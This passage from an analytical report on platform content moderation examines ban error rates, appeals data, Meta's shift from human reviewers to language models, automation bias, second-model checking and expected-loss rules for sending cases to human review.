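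That 59% combines two opposite kinds of error. The Centre overturned 52% of platforms' decisions to remove a post and 63% of their decisions to leave up something a user wanted removed. In one case, Meta wrongly removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude from Facebook, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026, after the Centre recommended showing it to adults only. Platforms don't have to follow such recommendations.

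In another 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. These rulings don't show whether the original decisions were wrong, because nobody at the Centre saw what the users posted. Counting them would raise the users' success rate to 88%.

### Permanent bans

Independent evidence is scarcest for bans. The Appeals Centre Europe began taking disputes over suspended accounts in June 2025 and had received more than 5,000 eligible ones by March 2026. It asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but they usually said they couldn't find it or sent something else, such as the user's profile bio. The Centre could decide fewer than 150 of the disputes on the evidence, and it overturned 35% of those suspensions.

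Two of the Centre's cases concern TikTok. It upheld the suspension of a Dutch user whose post had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. It overturned the suspension of a Romanian user for hate speech, because the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the decision.

The 35% covers only cases where users chose to complain and platforms chose to hand over the evidence, so it can't be applied to suspensions in general. The Centre also doesn't take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. It wouldn't have heard a case like that of Lauren Anderson, the Denver professor who lost her account after a break-in, even if she had lived in the EU.

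Nobody can calculate the precision of bans from Meta's figures for content, because one ban may follow ten removals, another a single post, and another no post at all. Meta says it regularly audits the accounts it bans under its rules on dangerous organisations, but it gives no error rate.

AI companies also ban accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares this period with late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2025. For late 2025, the appeals and reversals come from Anthropic, and the number of bans comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that cites the company's total. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

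| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Users appealed roughly 3.5% of bans in both periods, so a greater readiness to appeal doesn't explain the extra reversals. Either a larger share of the users who appealed had been wrongly banned, or Anthropic's reviewers had become more willing to reverse bans. Timing may also explain a little of the difference, since Anthropic can decide an appeal in the period after the ban.

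The mix of bans may also have changed. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company bans people for breaking its usage policy and for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. Mistaking someone's location is very different from wrongly accusing them of planning violence, but the totals don't separate the two.

If every reversal was right and every other ban was justified, Anthropic wrongly banned 0.37% of the accounts it closed in the first half of 2026. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the error rate was at least 10%, or about 1.2 million accounts. That is probably too high, because someone who opens fake accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal. An audit of just 1,000 randomly chosen bans could narrow this range. If reviewers found 10% of them wrong, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 12%, assuming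 the reviewers made no mistakes.

### Languages and groups

Errors also affect some users more than others. Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook showed that its terrorism classifiers often wrongly flagged harmless Arabic posts. York and McSherry still open their 2026 article with this finding, though the classifiers it describes are now several years old. Meta's newer precision figures can't show whether the problem has improved, because the company samples content in many languages but reports one average for each platform. Meta could report 91% precision even if half the removals in one language were wrong, as long as that language made up only one removal in twenty and precision was about 93% for the rest.

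The EU's template was supposed to fill this gap by requiring error rates for each of the 24 official EU languages. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven and Pinterest none. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave figures by country instead, and Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of a post. Figures by country are a poor substitute, since a high error rate for Arabic speakers in France would hardly affect the French average. Even full compliance wouldn't update the leaked statistic, because Arabic isn't an official EU language.

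More recent evidence on particular languages therefore comes from experiments such as the Tamil-English one described earlier, in which both detectors wrongly flagged more harmless statements in mixed language than in English. Neither detector was a platform's own, but the result suggests the problem isn't limited to the classifiers in the leaked documents.

For groups defined by something other than language, disputes about hate speech suggest that platforms make errors in both directions. The Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after somebody reported them as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform on 70%. The targets included Roma, migrants, LGBTQI+ people and religious minorities. The Centre also reviewed 77 posts that platforms had removed as hate speech and found 35 of the removals wrong. Users and organisations chose which cases to send, so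 neither share is an error rate for all such decisions.

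## Are human reviewers more accurate than the systems they check?

A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes only if she judges at least some cases better than it does. Meta claims that its staff are now less accurate than its software on average. In July 2026 its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the company's latest software found 10% more violations than its reviewers did, with 13% fewer mistakes, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

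### Meta's case for letting AI decide first

The two figures come from tests of language models that Meta has run since March, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report. They are consistent with the results Meta published in March, which include more than the gains on sexual solicitation mentioned earlier. One tool stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught before. Another cut user reports of impersonated public figures by 80%. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Without a good model, users whose language no available reviewer can read may get no competent review.

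Meta is acting on these results. It plans to replace most of its human reviewers, according to press coverage from 25 June 2026 collected in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that language models had already taken over about half of all requests for human review and are supposed to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year.

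Meta's public statements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the comparison, including how many cases the tests covered, how Meta chose them, which rules they involved, and whether a "mistake" means a wrongful removal or any wrong decision. The error rate is also missing, so 13% fewer mistakes could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%. Like Meta's overall precision, the average may hide a worse result on grave accusations. Suppose a test contains 9,000 spam cases and 1,000 threats. If people get 900 spam cases and 100 threats wrong, and the software gets 670 and 200 wrong, the software makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on threats.

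Meta hasn't said who decided the right answer in each test case. It compares new models with its most experienced reviewers, but it deploys a model once the model consistently beats current methods, which include ordinary staff and older software. A deployed model could therefore still be less accurate than those reviewers. According to heise online, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If people with the same habits marked the tests, a mistake that reviewers often make could count as a correct answer.

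Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless content and that the company lacks adequate measures of their performance. Meta denies this, and the employees gave no figures. When asked about five disputed bans, Roberts said older tools had imposed them all. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new tools.

### A test against professional reviewers

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison of six models with professional reviewers. It used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three subjects that some advertisers avoid. A little over half of the videos contained the subject in question. The table gives precision, then recall, for the reviewers and three of the models.

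| Reviewer | Drugs, alcohol and tobacco | Death, injury and war | Children's content | Cost of all 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98%, 98% | 98%, 96% | 99%, 97% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83%, 99% | 86%, 95% | 83%, 99% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 86%, 98% | 88%, 91% | 87%, 97% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94%, 92% | 94%, 64% | 93%, 92% | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash found about as many of the videos that should be flagged as human reviewers did, but 16% of its flags were wrong overall, compared with 2% of the reviewers' flags. A wrong flag loses an advertiser one place to advertise. If the same flag closed an account, Gemini's higher rate of wrong flags would matter far more than its similar success at finding videos. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the videos showing death, injury or war.

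Human review costs about 65 cents a video, compared with about two cents for Flash-Lite. It is therefore expensive to have people watch every video, but much less so to have them confirm the few flags that could lead to a ban.

The comparison probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy relative to the models'. The reviewers' own labels were used as the correct answers, and a senior colleague checked only a sample, so a mistake outside the sample counted as correct for them and as an error for any model that disagreed. A model can't score higher than the people who wrote the answers in a test of this kind. The models in the video test are also old by 2026 standards, so the reviewers' lead may well have shrunk since. All four researchers work for Zefr, a brand-safety company.

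### How often moderators disagree

Accuracy is harder to define when moderators disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, which are volunteer-run topic communities on Reddit. The logs contain 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment.

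Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the log entries. Of these, 46% involved at least one bot and typically began when a bot removed a comment and a person restored it. One bot deleted a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched "tren". The paper attributes 87% of all disputes to bots, which seems inconsistent with its finding that 54% involved only people. The 87% probably applies only to disputes in which a bot took part.

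These reversals don't give the bots' error rate, because nobody rechecked most of the bots' decisions. They are also weak evidence about current AI, because the researchers left out everything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of the removals they describe came from simple keyword filters.

Disputes between human moderators are more relevant to the value of a confirming review. They make up about 7% of the log, which probably understates how often moderators would disagree, because the 4.3 million actions concern 3.7 million comments and so most comments were reviewed only once. When one moderator reversed another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average, a small advantage in communities where some moderators had served for years.

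Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models 24,000 of the cases, half of them disputed, and asked whether each comment should stay up. They scored the models on a scale where guessing would earn about 0.5 and perfect agreement with the moderators' final decision 1. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on disputes involving a bot, and 0.51 on disputes among people.

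The researchers conclude that better models may not solve the problem. That may be right as long as models are given only the comment and a description of the community with its rules, as these were. Moderators could read the whole conversation, and about 40% of the comments were in the log because someone had put an entire thread under review. The text of those comments alone may give no clue to the decision. The study didn't test how well people would do with only the text. It also treated the last decision as correct, and its sample consists mainly of political and controversial communities that had chosen to publish their logs.

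### When a less accurate reviewer helps

Even if Meta's figures are right, people may still do better on some cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with fact-checking, which resembles moderation in that a person must judge a text against evidence. An AI system rated 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate and was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people who rated the same sentences without help were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the majority's answer was used for each sentence.

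On the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, however, the system was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone. This worked because the system's confidence was fairly well calibrated. A platform with badly calibrated confidence scores would send many of the wrong cases to its reviewers.

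Those people hadn't seen the system's answer. Reviewers who do see it may accept it without checking enough, a tendency known as automation bias. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of assistance. People relied too much on the system when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence, and with that evidence combined accuracy reached 91.3%. As people got better with practice, however, even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards an answer began to do harm.

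Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran an experiment closer to content moderation. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network under the right legal category. One group saw a single category suggested by AI, with a short reason. Another saw AI arguments for and against several categories, and a third worked without AI. Each participant in the first two groups received correct help on one illegal post and deliberately wrong help on another.

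| What people saw | Right category when the AI was right | Right category when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 87% | 46% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against several categories | 82% | 74% | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, more than half of the people who saw a single suggestion chose a wrong category, although some may have picked a different one from the AI's. The AI's plausible mistakes reduced accuracy the most. The small difference when the AI was right may be due to chance. The extra 32 seconds seem modest, and would add about 97 hours of work across the 10,900 flagged accounts in the earlier example.

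Choosing the right category didn't make people more lenient, though. When the AI's wrong suggestion was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments on both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion. That difference may also be chance, but it is a reason to have reviewers judge the violation and the penalty separately.

Other evidence is less clear. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant five points when it was wrong. The model's wrong answers did not make people less accurate, although the paper calls this pattern over-reliance.

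Trained moderators may also resist bad advice better than the participants in most experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Moderators have the expertise, but if their employer rewards speed, they also have a reason, like the online workers, to accept the machine's answer quickly.

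### Ben Green's objection

Experience in the field doesn't always keep reviewers from trusting a system too much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. Drawing on such findings, he examines 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

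Green therefore makes the more serious charge that, if reviewers provide little real protection, their presence makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. It also shifts blame from the officials and suppliers responsible for the system to employees with little power over it. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then responded to criticism by calling it only a second opinion that staff would review. A platform could similarly deflect criticism by saying that a person confirms every ban, which would be true even if reviewers had only a few seconds per case.

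Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed and that operators have caught machine errors. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their software's mistakes. They therefore disagree partly about whether employers can create conditions in which people succeed, and Green is much more doubtful.

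His examples also differ from moderation because a judge can't immediately check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, while a moderator can open a picture flagged as child abuse and see what it shows. The 2025 survey notes that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict future events, which is harder. This objection is stronger for pictures than for violent threats, where the reviewer has to judge whether the person means it.

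Green recommends improving an algorithm that people often need to overrule, or no longer using it. When violations are very rare, even accurate software produces mostly false flags, so improving it may not be enough. The software can still be used to find cases for people to judge.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to justify in writing why it needs one, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win public approval. A company could adopt the evidence requirement without waiting for a law. Before telling users that a person confirms every ban, it could measure how often its reviewers reject wrong flags.

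### What makes a review substantive

Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight works only if the human overseer can change the outcome, knows enough about the case, is in control of their own actions and wants to reduce the risk. All four conditions apply in practice to moderation.

A reviewer needs authority to overrule the software, and her decision has to take effect. Sterz and colleagues give a broken stop button as an example of power that is only apparent. Discord's reviewers had a similar problem when a bug kept bans in place that should have been lifted. Reviewers also lack real authority if a company punishes them for clearing a violator but never for confirming a false flag.

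To know enough, a reviewer needs to see the conversation, the account's history and, where the software suspects a serious crime, the login records, and needs time to read them. No source here gives a minimum review time, and a fixed one would make little sense, since a reviewer can assess a chessboard in seconds but may need an hour for a long exchange of threats. A company can instead check whether reviewers opened the evidence on which the decision depends.

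Time and attention are linked, but few measurements come from moderation. *Power Echoes* (2026) states that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment, citing earlier research but giving no figure. Levi and colleagues cite research on the psychological harm that distressing material does to reviewers. This harm is reason enough to limit their exposure, but it doesn't show how many more mistakes they make after hours of such material. A company could find out by comparing error rates early and late in a shift, and before and after a change in workload.

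To limit automation bias, the reviewer can look at the post, the rule and the context, and record her verdict with a short reason before she sees the software's score. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. The reviewer would still know that something had flagged the case, so the company should mix in some unflagged cases to keep her from assuming guilt.

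A second reader also helps, but less than if readers' errors were independent. In the fact-checking experiment, each sentence had about five or six ratings. If each person had been right 75% of the time and their errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, presumably because many people misjudged the same sentences. A second reader should not see the first one's verdict, because that would make their errors even more alike.

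To test whether review works, the company secretly adds cases with known answers to the queue, including innocent accounts that the software wrongly flagged. If a reviewer confirms ten of 200 such flags, her error rate is about 5%. If she confirms 100, it is 50%, and her review adds little more than delay. The two reviewers in the earlier example had these error rates. The seeded cases have to be as hard as real ones, because every reviewer would look careful if the test cases were obvious mistakes, such as flagged chessboards.

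### Could a second model do the reviewing?

A second model costs far less than a human reviewer and doesn't get tired or distressed. Like any second check, it helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) reports that when two models both erred on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

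Song tested the idea on code and documents instead of moderation. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces written by one model and had several models look for them. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one review with one by a strong model from another company raised the figure to 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did almost as well, so the gain may have come from that model's ability and not from combining different models. A cheaper model from a third company was no better than the original model checking itself. The study is a preprint by a single author, who discloses gaps in the records of the original model's reviews.

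If the result carries over to moderation, a platform would do better to check a ban with a strong model from another developer than to run its own model twice. The second model would also need the evidence a careful person would use. If it saw only the pictures from Lauren Anderson's hijacked Facebook account, it would probably repeat the first model's mistake. It might notice the intruder if it also had the login records, perhaps more reliably than a hurried reviewer would. A company could test this with the same seeded cases it uses to test human reviewers.

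For now, a second model seems better suited to selecting cases for human review than to replacing the reviewers. If two models disagree about an account, the company has a good reason to delay the ban until a person has reviewed it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistake. In the video test, all six models, from three developers, classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, while the human reviewers classified it correctly.

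## Which cases should go to a specialist, and in what order?

Reviewers with the right training are scarce. Lykouris and Weng note in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer, and the total doesn't show how many of the 15,000 could judge a violent threat or a question about viruses. How a company should use its specialists' time depends on how likely each flag is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

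### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a flagged account is breaking a serious rule, and assume for now that it is calibrated. C_FP is the cost of banning an innocent user (a false positive), and C_FN is the cost of leaving a violator alone (a false negative). If the company bans the account, its expected loss, meaning the average over many such cases, is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × C_FN. Banning is cheaper when

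p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a wrongful ban does 50 units of harm and a missed violator does 10. Without a reviewer, the company should ban a user only if the probability that they are a violator is above 50/60, or about 83%.

If the company follows the verdict of a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, about violators and innocent users alike, it bans 5% of the innocent users and leaves 5% of the violators alone. Its expected loss is then 0.05 × (1 − p) × 50 + 0.05 × p × 10.

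| Probability of a violation | Loss if the company does nothing | Loss if it bans at once | Loss if it follows the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.80 | 46.00 | 2.34 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 9.90 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

When an account is 90% likely to be violating, review cuts the expected loss from 5 to 0.70, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 4.30. At 99%, even a free review doesn't help, because an account that the reviewer clears is still about 84% likely to be violating, and the company would do slightly better to ban it anyway. At 8%, review doesn't help either, because even an account that the reviewer confirms is only 62% likely to be violating, which is too low for a ban. A free review by this reviewer is worthwhile between about 21% and 99%, and one that costs 1 unit is worthwhile between about 29% and 97%.

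At 0.99, banning immediately and following the reviewer lead to nearly equal losses but harm different people. Of 10,000 accounts at that level, 100 belong to innocent people. If the company bans all 10,000 at once, the loss is 100 × 50 = 5,000. If it follows the reviewer, it wrongly bans only five people but leaves 495 violators alone, for a loss of 5,200. If a wrongful ban counts as a loss of 100 instead of 50, the totals become 10,000 and 5,450, and review is clearly better. Someone who takes losing 20 years of photographs seriously might well choose the higher figure.

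The company could also require two reviewers to clear an account before reopening it. The second reviewer would see only the accounts cleared by the first, about 6% of the total. At 0.99, this would cut the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.07 if the two reviewers' errors were independent. They usually aren't, so the real gain would be smaller.

People have to judge how bad each kind of error is, because no calculation can determine it. Yadav, who applies the same rule to individual comments, assumes that leaving up a toxic comment is five times as bad as removing a harmless one. A comment should then be removed if the chance that it is toxic is above 1/6, or about 17%. That may be reasonable for a single comment, but few people would accept a permanent ban when there is an 83% chance that the user is innocent.

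### Holding the account during the wait

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer decides immediately. Suppose instead that the queue is slow, and a violator does 6 of the 10 units of harm before the review. If the probability that the user is a violator is 0.90, keeping the account open until the review has an expected loss of 5.83, compared with 5 for banning at once. If the company freezes the account during the wait, and a freeze does 2 units of harm to an innocent user, the expected loss falls to 0.89.

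The same formula gives the threshold for a hold. An unnecessary hold does 2 units of harm and failing to hold a violator does 6, so the company should hold the account when the probability of a violation is above 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. A company can therefore have good reason to hold an account at a much lower probability than it would need to close it.

A hold does this little harm only if it is short. If it does an innocent user 2 units of harm a week, it has done as much harm as a ban after 25 weeks. The nutrition coach who got her accounts back after nine months waited longer than that. The company can also make the hold less harmful, for example by blocking new posts but letting the user download photographs and stop paying for advertisements.

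All these thresholds fail if p is wrong. Suppose a review costs 1 and an account's score is as inflated as those in Yadav's test, where 0.97 corresponded to about 49%. Using 0.97, the company expects to lose 1.50 by banning the account and 1.56 by reviewing it, so it bans the account without review. If the true probability is 0.49, the expected loss is actually 25.50 from banning and 2.52 from review.

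A hold leaves more room for error, since 49% is still above its 25% threshold. But it can still be the wrong choice. If the company believes accounts are 50% likely to be violating when the true figure is 8%, holding them leads to an average loss of 1.84, compared with 0.48 for leaving them open during the wait.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

A company can train a second program to predict a model's mistakes instead of relying on the model's own score. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for nine language models in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Most of the team work for Zefr, the company behind the comparison of models with professional video reviewers.

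Their method has four stages:

1. A language model reads the item and the rule, and answers with one digit. The digits stand for no violation, a violation, too little evidence, and a rule that doesn't settle the case.
2. Software checks that the answer is one of these four digits, and asks again if it isn't.
3. The software records several signs of uncertainty, including how the model spread its probability over the possible answers, how confident it claimed to be, and whether it gave one of the two inconclusive answers.
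4. A simple statistical program, trained on cases with known answers, turns these signs into a probability that the model is right. Cases below a threshold go to a person.

Bachar and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised the combined cost of reviews and undetected errors, with a review costing about 0.64 times as much as an error. They tested their method on roughly 900 decisions that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made about English text. They report a combined cost of $38 and 148 reviews, compared with $132 and 331 reviews for the best of three simple rules. That rule looks only at the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answers.

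The dollar figures exaggerate the benefit because the formula behind them counts each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts that cost again. The accuracy scores in the paper make it possible to work out how many of the model's 150 errors each method caught, and so to recalculate the costs:

| Method | Reviews | Errors missed | Total cost, where one missed error costs 1 |
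|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Simple rule | 331 | 33 | 245 |
| Bachar and colleagues | 148 | 45 | 140 |

The new method is still much cheaper than the simple rule, but only about 7% cheaper than having no reviewers. Review can save little when it costs almost two thirds as much as the mistake it prevents. A wrongful ban should cost far more than that relative to a review. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, both methods cost less than half as much as no review. Above about 15 times, the simple rule becomes the cheapest option because it misses 12 fewer errors than the new method, although the company could also adjust the new method to send more cases to people.

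Results on videos were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the method reduced the number of reviews from 90 to 20, which Bachar and colleagues count as a 22% saving. Judging by their accuracy scores, those 20 reviews caught only about eight of the model's 45 errors. A company that judged the method by its reported cost could easily overlook the errors it missed.

The two inconclusive answers may be the most useful for assigning cases. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with too little evidence to a senior reviewer and using cases that the rule doesn't settle to improve the rule. An experienced reviewer can look for a missing part of the conversation, but if the rule itself is unclear, even experienced reviewers may disagree.

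### Cases that divide people

A model can be confident about a comment that people disagree about. The model that Yadav tested gave a score of 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. To see how common this was, Yadav checked whether low confidence could identify the quarter of comments that divided raters most. Given one comment from that quarter and one from the rest, the model was less confident about the disputed one 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

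Yadav then had the model answer six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it contained an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. A comment counted as uncertain if the answers tended to be close to 50%. This measure picked out the disputed comment 75% of the time. It didn't work on hate-speech data from another platform, where the figure was 52%, so a company would need to find questions that match the disputes on its own service.

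The narrower questions also did almost nothing to reduce the cost of mistakes. Sending comments to reviewers in order of this measure cost about as much as sending them in random order, while using the model's ordinary confidence cost less. In Yadav's main example, a missed toxic comment costs 5, a wrongful removal 1 and a review 0.5. With these costs, review is worthwhile only when the probability of a violation is between 10% and 50%. The most disputed comments are near 50%, where a review costs about as much as it saves.

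Ordinary confidence did well partly by luck. When the model gave a score of 0.5, the true figure was about 0.24, close to the removal threshold of 0.17. The model therefore appeared least certain about roughly the comments where the decision mattered most. That could change if errors were weighted differently or the scores were corrected. A company with calibrated scores can avoid the problem by calculating the expected loss of its best automatic action and reviewing the cases where that loss is highest. In Yadav's test, this worked as well as ordinary confidence.

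Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, look for disputed cases by having five copies of one model argue different positions. They told each copy to focus on a different concern: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and gave its reasons, and a program measured how similar the five explanations were in meaning. The researchers sorted 1,000 posts into four groups, counting the copies as agreeing if at least four reached the same decision.

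| Decisions | Reasons | Posts | Average disagreement among human raters (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agreed | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about posts where the copies gave similar reasons but split on the decision. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that such cases may involve a conflict of values. One post read, "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The copies focused on harm and community norms decided to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law decided to keep it. But the disagreement might also have come from missing context, since the post doesn't identify "these people".

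Using the four groups, the system picked the more disputed of two posts 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a measure based only on the copies' votes. A program trained on examples of human disagreement reached 73%. The four groups' advantage over the vote-only measure disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions, so running one model repeatedly would not have been enough.

The results are less encouraging for a company that wants to reduce its reviewers' workload. The copies split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, though the share might be smaller in ordinary traffic. Wawer and Chudziak also propose letting software decide when the copies agree for similar reasons, yet people disagreed more about those posts than about posts where the copies agreed for different reasons. That group had only 41 posts, so the difference might not appear in a larger sample, but the results are still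 a poor basis for skipping review. The researchers tested how well the method predicts disagreement among raters, not whether it leads to better decisions by professional moderators.

For account bans, expected loss seems a better guide than disagreement to whether a case needs review, though disagreement may help decide who should review it. A disputed insult hardly needs a specialist if the worst outcome is one deleted comment. If the same insult could lead to a permanent ban, the company might ask several reviewers or the people who wrote the rule.

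### When there are more cases than reviewers

A good method for selecting cases can still send reviewers more than they can read. Suppose a post arrives every minute and the only reviewer needs two minutes for each. If software sends her every post, the queue grows by 30 posts an hour, and she will soon be judging posts that nobody looks at any more. If it sends her none, its mistakes go uncorrected. A fixed threshold for review can lead to either result when the number of posts or reviewers changes.

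Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that accounts for the length of the review queue. For each type of post, the software estimates how much harm its decision is likely to cause per day. It multiplies this by the number of days people will keep seeing the post and by a constant that reflects how long a queue the company will tolerate. The post goes to review only if the result is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting.

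For example, suppose the software's decision on a threat has an expected loss of 0.5 a day for 20 days, or 10 in total, and its decision on a spam post has an expected loss of 0.1 a day for five days, or 0.5 in total. If the constant is 2, the software sends a new threat to review if no more than 20 threats are waiting, and a new spam post if no more than one spam post is waiting. It decides the rest without review. Reviewers therefore see some spam on quiet days and mostly threats on busy ones.

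The software multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the number reviewers can finish in an hour, then gives the reviewer the oldest post of the type with the highest product. If 30 text posts are waiting and reviewers can finish ten an hour, the product is 300. If 40 videos are waiting and reviewers can finish four an hour, it is 160, so the reviewer gets a text post. Potential harm affects which posts enter the queue, but not directly which one comes next.

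Lykouris and Weng prove that, in the worst case, the extra loss under a fixed threshold grows in proportion to the time posts stay visible, while under their rule it grows only with the square root of that time. If posts stay visible four times as long, the guaranteed limit on the extra loss doubles instead of quadrupling. In a simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two, their rule stayed close to an idealised benchmark. Five alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers but ignored how many posts were waiting.

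Each review also gives the classifier a labelled example to learn from, so software that only sends reviewers the kinds of post that look worth reviewing today may never learn about the others. In one simulation, half the text posts and 95% of the videos were harmful, but the software started with no information about videos. A standard learning method kept giving reviewers text posts because more of those were waiting. Reviewers never saw a video in 100,000 rounds, so the software never learned that it should remove most of them.

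Lykouris and Weng propose a second queue for posts that the software can't yet classify. It holds only one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. A platform could do the same for a new scam or a new coded threat. Reviewing a few examples early would help the classifier with later ones, even if none of the first examples looked urgent.

The mathematics makes two assumptions that matter for bans: that reviewers never make mistakes, and that the software's decision takes effect immediately but can be fully reversed. The second assumption suits a deleted post better than a closed account. For accounts, the closest equivalent is a temporary freeze. A violator can do little more harm with a frozen account, so waiting for review mostly hurts innocent users. Among 100 frozen accounts with a 50% probability of a violation, 50 belong to innocent users, compared with five among 100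 accounts at 95%. The company should therefore review the less certain group first, if the cases are otherwise similar.

That order would be dangerous when a hold can't stop the harm. A person who threatens to attack a neighbour can still carry out the attack after losing an account. The company should review such a case as soon as possible, whether or not it has frozen the account.

### General reviewers and specialists

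A company can save specialists' time by having general reviewers read the flags first. In the earlier example, 900 of the 10,900 flagged accounts belonged to violators. A careful general reviewer narrowed the list to 810 violators and about 500 innocent users. That precision of 62% is still below the 83% needed for a ban.

Suppose a specialist then reviews those 1,310 accounts and also confirms the flags on 90% of the violators and 5% of the innocent users. About 729 violators and 25 innocent users remain flagged, and precision rises to 97%. If a general review takes ten minutes and a specialist review takes 30, the specialists work about 655 hours. They would need 5,450 hours to review all 10,900 flags.

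The example again assumes that mistakes are independent, but a specialist who sees only what the general reviewer saw may make the same mistake. Specialists therefore need more evidence or different knowledge, and seniority alone adds little.

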